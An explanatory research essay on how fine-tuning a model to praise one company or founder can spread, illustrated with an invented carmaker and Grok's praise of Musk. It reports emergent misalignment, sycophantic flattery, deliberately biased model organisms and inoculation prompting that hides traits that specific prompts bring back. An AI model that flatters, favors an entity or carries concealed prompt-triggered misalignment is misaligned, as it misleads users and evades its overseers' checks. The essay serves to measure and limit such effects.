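According to the fan account, training changes the persona the model speaks as. The best evidence that training can do this comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the full paper behind OpenAI's finding of a "misaligned persona". The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, with only a few active at once. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked out the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned answers. The strongest activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others activate on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

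Under the proposed mechanism, a model learns many characters from its pretraining text. If training then rewards bad advice about cars, the model can easily fit the data by strengthening a character who gives bad advice. This also makes everything else that character would say more likely.

The style of the training data affected which character the models adopted. Wang and colleagues trained some models on subtly wrong advice and others on cartoonishly wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor. The second group gave more satirical and absurd answers to unrelated questions, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. This suggests that exaggerated praise of Brindle, unlike sober praise, could produce a caricature of a fan.

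Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn the idea into a general rule. They predict that training a model to give a particular answer to a prompt makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. In one of their examples, a model trained to use archaic bird names then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

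An invented example shows what this rule implies for praise. Before training, Brindle's model treats its assistant as an engineer with a probability of 90%, a salesperson with 9% and a devoted fan with 1%. An engineer would call a car "flawless" in 10% of answers, a salesperson in 50% and a fan in 90%. Each starting probability is multiplied by the chance of five such answers in a row, and the results are rescaled to total 100%. The probability of the fan is then 68%, and after ten answers it is 98%.

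Now suppose the answers only mention that the car did well in the side-impact test. An engineer would write that 60% of the time, a salesperson 30% and a fan 5%. After five such answers, the probability that the writer is the engineer is more than 99%.

The fan account and the bonus account predict different effects from mild praise. If training selects a character, mild praise selects a mild one, and no amount of it should produce superlatives. But if training raises a bonus, even mild praise can produce superlatives, as long as the founder never loses.

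The two accounts also imply different ways to undo the effect. If training gave the founder a bonus, training on comparisons that the founder loses should limit it, while answers about other subjects should do little. If training produced a persona, any evidence of a different character should weaken it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused. A similar amount of correct health advice, which was unrelated to code, left only 0.5% misaligned answers. That supports the persona account for misalignment, but nobody has tried the same with praise.

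Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior their rule explains. They discuss a Claude model that worked out in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself, which no ordinary character would do. Their best guess is that the model was portraying the assistant badly, as an actor might when given contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but an account that treats odd behavior as bad acting is hard to refute, and it could also accommodate Grok's stranger answers.

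### An owner's model, or a question that wants a winner

The identity account makes the clearest prediction, which *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* tested. Giving a model a false identity usually reversed its preference between companies but only slightly shifted its preference between CEOs. The mere appearance of a name in the prompt was not responsible, since models told "You are not ChatGPT" often leaned further toward the competitor.

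In the same study, the measured preference depended heavily on the form of the question. The researchers converted the models' ratings of job candidates and products into the chance that the option matching the model's identity would come out ahead, which was 65.6%. Most of the word-sorting scores were far more lopsided. A model can therefore rate two options only slightly apart and still choose one of them much more often.

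Models can get forced comparisons wrong even when they favor nobody. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. The models often chose the river that was shorter by their own figures. The order of the names usually mattered more than fame. Models were roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the more famous entity was also the larger one. Names that often appear near words like "longest" also had a slight advantage.

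Musk is extremely famous, and many texts call him the richest person in the world. Both facts could lead a model to favor him in comparisons without any trained stance. But these effects are modest, and other famous people, including James and Einstein, should benefit from them too. Lehmann and colleagues also found that models' comparisons agreed more closely with their own figures when they reasoned step by step. If Musk's lead comes from a shortcut, such as relying on his fame, it should therefore shrink when the model first sets out what it knows about each person.

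### How the explanations fare

Chu and Hou's skincare test is the clearest case of forced choice combined with a small bonus. The real brand's 670 straight wins imply log-odds of at least about 5, yet a slightly better rating for a rival cancelled that lead. The size of g is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strongly the model reacts to real differences. Star ratings quickly outweigh the name, but "fitness" and "greatness" have no such numbers, so a small bonus can have a large effect.

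In the company experiment, the model seems to have learned a negative bias toward one name. If it had taken on the character of an angry consumer advocate, it should have criticized the other companies too. A change in character better explains ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, because they appeared in answers on all sorts of subjects.

Grok's behavior is harder to classify. A halo effect alone doesn't easily explain Musk's wins in degrading contests, because models can distinguish desirable choices from undesirable ones. When Berg and Kaiser asked which place to avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it with the original question.

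A bias toward rating Musk as *better at* things, rather than as good, would explain why Grok picked him even in degrading contests. It would apply to any question about who is better at something, however unpleasant the activity. Asking Grok who would be *worse* at drinking urine would help test this. If the bias is about ability, Grok should pick someone else. If it picks Musk again, it is picking him regardless of what the question asks.

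Grok's choice of Shohei Ohtani as a batter suggests that any bonus it gave Musk was limited. Being forced to choose between two names can't fully explain the superlatives, because Grok also named Musk as the greatest person in modern history without being given such a choice.

If Grok had taken on a fan persona, it should also have flattered other people, or at least written about them differently. A fan of Musk might disparage his rivals, and Grok rejected a claim from Bill Gates that it accepted from Musk. But it gave Einstein and James plenty of credit before ranking Musk above them, which is odd for a fan. Grok 4.1 agreed with users' mistakes more often than Grok 4, so it may have become more ingratiating in general. The reports cover Grok's answers about Musk, and nobody checked its other responses from that week, such as its comments on users' poems.

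Grok's company identity explains its searches for Musk's opinions in July much better than it explains the praise in November. Nobody has tested whether giving Grok another company's identity would have ended the praise.

The most likely cause of the November answers, though still a guess, is that the model moderately favored Musk in contests of ability and users asked about contests that had no factual answer. That would explain why the worst answers were about holistic fitness and applied smarts rather than, say, the 100-meter record.

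### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on mild praise of one entity and then counted the superlatives it produced. The closest work is *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which measures how often ordinary models praise users more than their answers deserve. On moral reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of responses, GPT-5.4 in 53.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7%. Claude's rate on economics was only 1.3%. Excess praise was much more common where no answer is plainly right, but the study didn't train a stance, and it measured praise of the user.

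A proper test could use an invented founder, so that the model hasn't already read about the person. Researchers would first teach every copy of a model the same facts about the founder and twenty invented rivals, including running times and test scores. They would then train each copy on the same number of examples, varying only how the examples portray the founder.

| Training examples | Superlatives if a bonus is responsible | Superlatives if a fan persona is responsible |
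|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers | None beyond the original model's | None beyond the original model's |
| Mild praise, no comparisons | A few | Hardly any |
| Mild praise, and the founder wins every comparison | Many | Hardly any |
| Mild praise, and the founder loses when the facts favor a rival | A few | Hardly any |
| Gushing praise, no comparisons | Many, about the founder only | Many, about other people as well |

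The test questions would separate the other two explanations. Each comparison should have one version that requires a winner and one that allows a tie, with the names in both orders. If superlatives disappear when a tie is possible, the question was producing them. Half the conversations should tell the model that the founder's company made it, and half that a rival's company did. If the praise changes with the company named, the model's stated identity contributes to it. The set should also include contests nobody would want to win, asked both ways round, and some poems written by users.

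Graders should score the strength of the praise as well as its frequency. Superlatives may be rare. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives a requirement of nearly 800 answers from each copy to detect a rise from 1% to 3% of answers. Each version also needs several training runs.

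## Predicting and limiting the spread

Running an experiment like that for every product would be expensive. Brindle's engineers would rather estimate the spread from something they already have, such as the training data or the model's answers about safety.

### A line between trained and untrained questions

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tried the first approach. They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to show one of two traits. One was unsafe advice, such as telling a beginner skateboarder to start with stair sets and skip the protective gear, which they taught with questions about medicine or extreme sports. The other was sycophancy, which they taught with legal or medical questions in which the user states a false belief and the model agrees. They counted how often each trait appeared on the trained subject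 and on others, such as home repairs or finance. By varying settings such as the learning rate, they produced some copies that barely learned the trait and others that almost always showed it.

Neither rate can go below 0% or above 100%, so a plot of one against the other tends to curve. The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, straightens it. It converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 98% about 2 and 16% about −1. After the transform, the rates lie close to a line:

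Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

The intercept α is the level of spread when the trained rate is 50%, and the slope β is how fast the spread grows as the model learns. Each pair of subjects has its own line. For medical advice and home repairs, a single line fitted all five models with an *R*² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Because predicting a new model is harder than fitting models already measured, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median *R*² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, *R*² was below 0, which means the prediction was worse than guessing the fifth model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, and sycophancy probably had the higher *R*² because it varied more between copies. The predictions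 are accurate enough to warn that spread will be large, but not to distinguish 3% from 8%.

The rates also depend on the judge's instructions. When Mukherjee and colleagues rescored the medical and home-repair answers with the stricter instructions from the original insecure-code study, the share rated unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%, but the roughly straight lines remained.

### Learning less or spreading less

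A developer can reduce spread by teaching the trait less well, which moves the model down the line, or by finding a training method with a flatter line. Mukherjee and colleagues found slopes of 0.63 and 0.37 for medical advice and home repairs, depending on which layers they trained. If, for illustration, both lines had an intercept of −0.5, a trained rate of 84% (a probit of 0.994) would give −0.5 + 0.63 × 0.994 = 0.126 with the steeper slope, which converts back to 55%. The flatter slope would give −0.132, or 45%.

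| Rate on the trained subject | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.63 | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 79% | 60% |

In this illustration the flatter line helps only once the model shows the trait more than half of the time.

The usual ways to restrain training barely changed the slope. In Qwen2.5-14B, LoRA adapters of various sizes and full fine-tuning gave slopes within 0.13 of each other. So did various strengths of weight decay, which keeps weights small. Changing these settings mostly moved the model along the same line. Another possible explanation for Drake and Eberstadt's results is therefore that their LoRA copy simply learned its task more strongly than the fully fine-tuned one.

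When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers, the slope for unsafe advice was lower than when they trained only the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons within a model. They also compared copies whose rates of unsafe advice on the trained subject were within 2 points of each other. Across all such comparisons, training the last layers reduced unsafe advice elsewhere by a median of only 2 points, but the median reduction was 28 points where both copies gave unsafe advice at least half of the time. Restricting training to later layers can also limit useful learning. A reading-comprehension skill carried over to new texts less well when it was trained into those layers.

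The method failed for sycophancy. Whichever layers were trained, the models were sycophantic about as often on other subjects as on the trained one. Of the two traits, sycophancy is closer to praise, since the judge's definition included excessive flattery. Agreeing with a user also looks much the same in law and finance, whereas dangerous medical advice requires particular claims about medicine.

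Mukherjee and colleagues did not test a stance toward a named entity. If praise for Brindle behaved like sycophancy, training the last layers wouldn't limit its spread. But the dislike in the company experiment hardly spread to other companies, whereas the rates for sycophancy were equal. Brindle's engineers would have to fit a separate line for each of the five places where spread can appear.

It is also unclear why the choice of layer matters. Adding a vector for unsafe advice worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no steady trend with depth. The constant-vector account of fine-tuning therefore doesn't explain this result by itself.

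### Predicting from the training data

Persona vectors offer a prediction before any training takes place. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Persona Vectors*. To build one for flattery, researchers record a model's activations on flattering answers and on plain ones, average each set, and subtract:

**v** = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

They can then measure how far a dataset lies along that direction. Let **h** be the model's average activations on an answer. The projection difference is the average, over all training questions, of

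(**h**(training answer) − **h**(the model's own answer)) · **v** ÷ ‖**v**‖

The second term accounts for any of the trait that the questions alone could bring out. If Brindle's model already answers questions about airbags warmly, warm training answers won't change it much. In an invented example, the model's own answers average 1.9 along the flattery vector. Sober training answers average 2.1, a difference of 0.2, and gushing ones average 4.6, a difference of 2.7. The engineers should expect the gushing dataset to make the model more flattering, and they could look for the answers in it that contribute most.

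As Mukherjee and colleagues note, shifts toward a persona vector can predict changes in behavior. But the measure covers only traits that somebody thought of beforehand, and OpenAI, for example, would not have built a vector for goblins. It also gives the direction of a change but not where it will appear, so a high flattery score for a dataset would not show whether the model will flatter the founder, the user or both. The similar vector test for animals also missed some preferences that can be transmitted.

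### Requesting the unwanted trait during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds to the training examples an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction after training. Two groups published the idea in October 2025 after discovering that they were both working on it.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) showed that requesting a trait in the training prompts can make a model less likely to show it after training. The training data were answers to math problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters. Qwen2.5-7B normally learns both habits from these answers. When the training prompts included an instruction to respond in Spanish, the trained model wrote capitalized English in 75% of its answers to a prompt asking it to be concise, though none of the training answers was in English. When they included an instruction to use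 capitals instead, it wrote Spanish with ordinary capitalization 96% of the time. The first result varied with the prompt, falling to 35% under another neutral one.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a simple model of why this works:

change without the instruction = *k* × (trait level in the training answers − level the instruction alone produces)

Here *k* measures how well a change learned with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. Suppose 90% of the training answers about Brindle gush, and the original model gushes 10% of the time. Ordinary training uses no such instruction, so the prompts are the same during and after training, *k* is 1, and gushing rises by 80 points. If the instruction "You adore Brindle" already makes the untrained model gush 80% of the time, and *k* is 0.8, training with it raises gushing on prompts without it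 by only 0.8 × (90 − 80) = 8 points, because the instructed model already gushed almost as often as the training answers do.

The model predicts that instructions that bring out a trait more strongly also suppress it better. In four tests, the correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, the correlation could not be calculated because the untrained model ignored the instructions.

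An instruction can also suppress traits the developer wants to keep. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction to be playful. The model learned neither trait, apparently because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. Similarly, the instruction "You adore Brindle" would keep the model from learning to praise the airbags if it also elicited that praise.

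The experiment closest to training a liking for one entity used owls. After training on numbers generated by a model that loved owls, GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favorite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Tan and colleagues found that instructions mentioning owls, even one about hating them, prevented the increase, while an instruction about loving birds did not. An instruction that mentions Brindle could therefore keep the model from learning the praise itself.

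Tan and colleagues had a more encouraging result with training on unpopular tastes in art and music, which had made models broadly misaligned. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment, and the models kept much of their unusual taste. This suggests that the instruction should name the unwanted character and leave out the stance. Brindle could try "You are a salesperson on commission", although nobody has tested such an instruction on praise for a company.

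An instruction's wording can greatly change its effect. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which it praised the user and confirmed the user's correct answer to a math problem. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but not the model's agreement with wrong answers. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the agreement, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

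### How the trait comes back

Inoculation can hide a trait instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models whose training data had led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. After training with one inoculation prompt, no answers did so without a system prompt, but 90% did when the inoculation prompt was present. Misaligned answers similarly fell from 11% to 2% without a system prompt, but rose to 13% under some other system prompts.

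A prompt can bring a trait back without requesting it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to an earlier stage of training and found that even negated versions of the instruction often brought misalignment back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behavior when their activations were closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording.

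A newly invented token may offer some protection, because users can't type it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that after standard inoculation, 12% to 32% of answers in its main comparisons were misaligned when a user typed the name of the suppressed trait. With a trained token in place of the name, at most 8% were misaligned. But the method failed on the sycophancy task that Wichers and colleagues had used, which is the paper's closest test to Brindle's problem.

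These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning or something close to it. In Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, inoculation was far less effective than persona-preserving regularization.

### Contests the founder should lose

Contrast examples are training examples in which the right answer is unfavorable to the entity. One for Brindle would compare its founder with a faster runner and say that the runner is fitter. The balanced answers in the company experiment were different because they were about unrelated topics.

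The bonus formula gives a rough idea of how many might be needed. Suppose that 2,000 training examples compare the founder with a rival who leads slightly in wit and by a lot in fitness. The founder wins every example about wit and loses every example about fitness. As before, training changes only one bonus. These are the results once the bonus settles:

| Contrast examples out of 2,000 | Founder wins on wit | Founder wins on fitness |
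|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% |
| 100 | 96% | 69% |
| 500 | 88% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 22% |

She would win on fitness only 5% of the time with the untrained model, so even 1,000 contrast examples don't undo the effect. A real model could learn to treat the two contests differently, but it's unclear how many examples it would need.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) provide the closest evidence in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions: one to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, one to choose low doses for Asian patients, and one to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients. Each dataset had 1,500 questions about the target group, labeled with the biased answer, and 500 contrast questions about other patients, labeled with the original answer. The table shows how often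 the models chose the biased answer, averaged over several preference-optimization settings.

| Bias | Target group, before and after | Other patients, before and after | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and arthritis | 4%, 86% | 2%, 2% | 0.00 |
| Asian patients and low doses | 26%, 65% | 24%, 26% | 0.04 |
| Young patients and aggressive treatment | 30%, 63% | 23%, 34% | 0.33 |

With one contrast example for every three biased ones, two of the biases stayed almost entirely on their target, but the third, about age, spread. A bias about age may be harder to confine because age is a matter of degree, and a patient of 35 resembles one of 28. A company's name doesn't vary by degree, so a bias about Brindle may be easier to confine. The tests were small, though, with 50 questions for each group.

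Wang and colleagues report that contrast examples helped, but they did not vary how many they used. No published experiment seems to have varied the number for a favorable stance. The advertising experiment also suggests that the mixture matters, but it doesn't show what proportion to use. Brindle could start with one contrast example in four and add more if the founder still wins contests she should lose.

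The medical data also suggest mixing examples where the biased answer is right with examples where it is wrong. In half of the questions about the target group, the biased answer was medically correct. If it had always been correct, the model could have answered well while ignoring the patient's group, and if it had always been wrong, the model would have lost too much medical accuracy. Brindle's comparisons should likewise include some that the founder deserves to win, because otherwise the model might learn that she loses at sports, whatever the facts.

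### Damage that can pass for spread

Narrow training can make a model worse in general, and a tester could mistake the damage for a spreading attitude. Wang and colleagues examined 80 released models that had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each training answer was a single "yes" or "no". The models' scores for general chat fell to 86% of the original model's, and one model gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. Terry's sports models, trained only on team names, had similar trouble explaining the political positions they expressed.

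The training method affects how much medical accuracy a model loses. Among the copies that learned the age bias, those trained on example answers kept 74% of the original model's medical accuracy, while those trained with preference optimization kept 88%. Preference optimization needed an extra term in its training objective to keep the preferred answer likely. Without it, 43% of the answers in the age experiment were unusable.

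Merging reduced the damage further. It takes a weighted average of the weights before and after training:

merged weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

For one copy with the age bias, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong and restored some of the model's medical accuracy. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to count as learned. Merging did not limit the spread in this case, since the bias toward other patients was also unchanged at 0.8.

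Mixing in ordinary chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to tell from the original model's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11% of the models' solutions to math problems contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing in such data without a specific reason. But Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in web text weakened the traces of narrow training, so whether to follow this advice depends on which problem is worse. Using the original model's own answers as the extra data might avoid introducing another style.

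For Brindle, the neutral control copy must have the same training method and extra chat data as the copy that learns praise. Otherwise, a change in how the model answers a question about a poem could come from the chat data rather than the praise.

### A test plan for Brindle

The engineers should write the test questions and set the limits before training starts. They need the original model, at least three copies trained on praise, and three trained on neutral answers about cars. The table gives one question for each context where the attitude might spread, but a real test needs at least a hundred for each.

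| Place | Question | Version for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Other qualities of Brindle | "Here is a test report on Brindle's seats. Are they comfortable?" | The same report with a rival's name |
| Connected entities | "Here is a short biography of Brindle's founder. How intelligent does she seem?" | The same biography with the name of a rival's founder |
| Unrelated topics | "Should the state inspect food factories?" | The same question after a conversation about Brindle |
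| The model's persona | "What do you think of my poem?" | The same poem after a conversation about Brindle |
| Other settings | A travel agent must choose between two rental cars | The same offers with the carmakers' names exchanged |

Swapping the names separates favor for Brindle from general enthusiasm. For the first two rows and the last, the useful figure is

adjusted rise = (Brindle − rival, in the praise copy) − (Brindle − rival, in the neutral copy)

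Suppose the praise copy calls Brindle's founder intelligent in 45% of answers and the rival's founder in 33%, while the neutral copy does so in 35% and 32%. The gap between the founders is 12 points in the praise copy and 3 in the neutral copy, so the adjusted rise is 9 points. For food factories and poems, the engineers should compare the two copies directly, both with and without the earlier conversation, so that they don't miss a change that appears only after Brindle has come up.

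A limit of 10 points for each place is a reasonable start, though the number is a judgment. Detecting an adjusted rise of that size reliably takes about 700 answers to each version from each copy. Asking many different questions is better than repeating a few questions hundreds of times, because answers to the same question tend to be alike.

Contests between the founder and other people need a stricter limit. The engineers should write 300 contests in which the facts plainly favor someone else, and put the founder's name first in half of them. If the model never picks her, its true rate of picking her in such contests is probably below 1%. A copy of the model that picks her more than three times should fail, even if its average praise looks moderate, because those are the answers people would share.

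The probit line can help engineers decide when to stop training. In the first Brindle example, praise for the cars' safety rose from 20% to 80%, while praise for the founder's intelligence rose from 30% to 45%. A probit line through those two points has a slope of 0.24 and predicts that praise for the founder will have risen 10 points, to 40%, when praise for safety reaches 62%. The engineers could fit a line like this to half a dozen short pilot runs, then save a copy of the model for full testing before the predicted spread reaches their limit. They would still need the full test because the line's predictions are typically off by 10 points.

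If a copy fails in one context, the engineers can add contrast examples for that context or try persona-preserving regularization, then train again. If they used inoculation, they should also test prompts that resemble the inoculation instruction, including ones that customers might type by accident. They should then test the copy they choose on a second set of questions that they didn't use to choose it, because the best of twenty copies on one set may have scored highest by luck.
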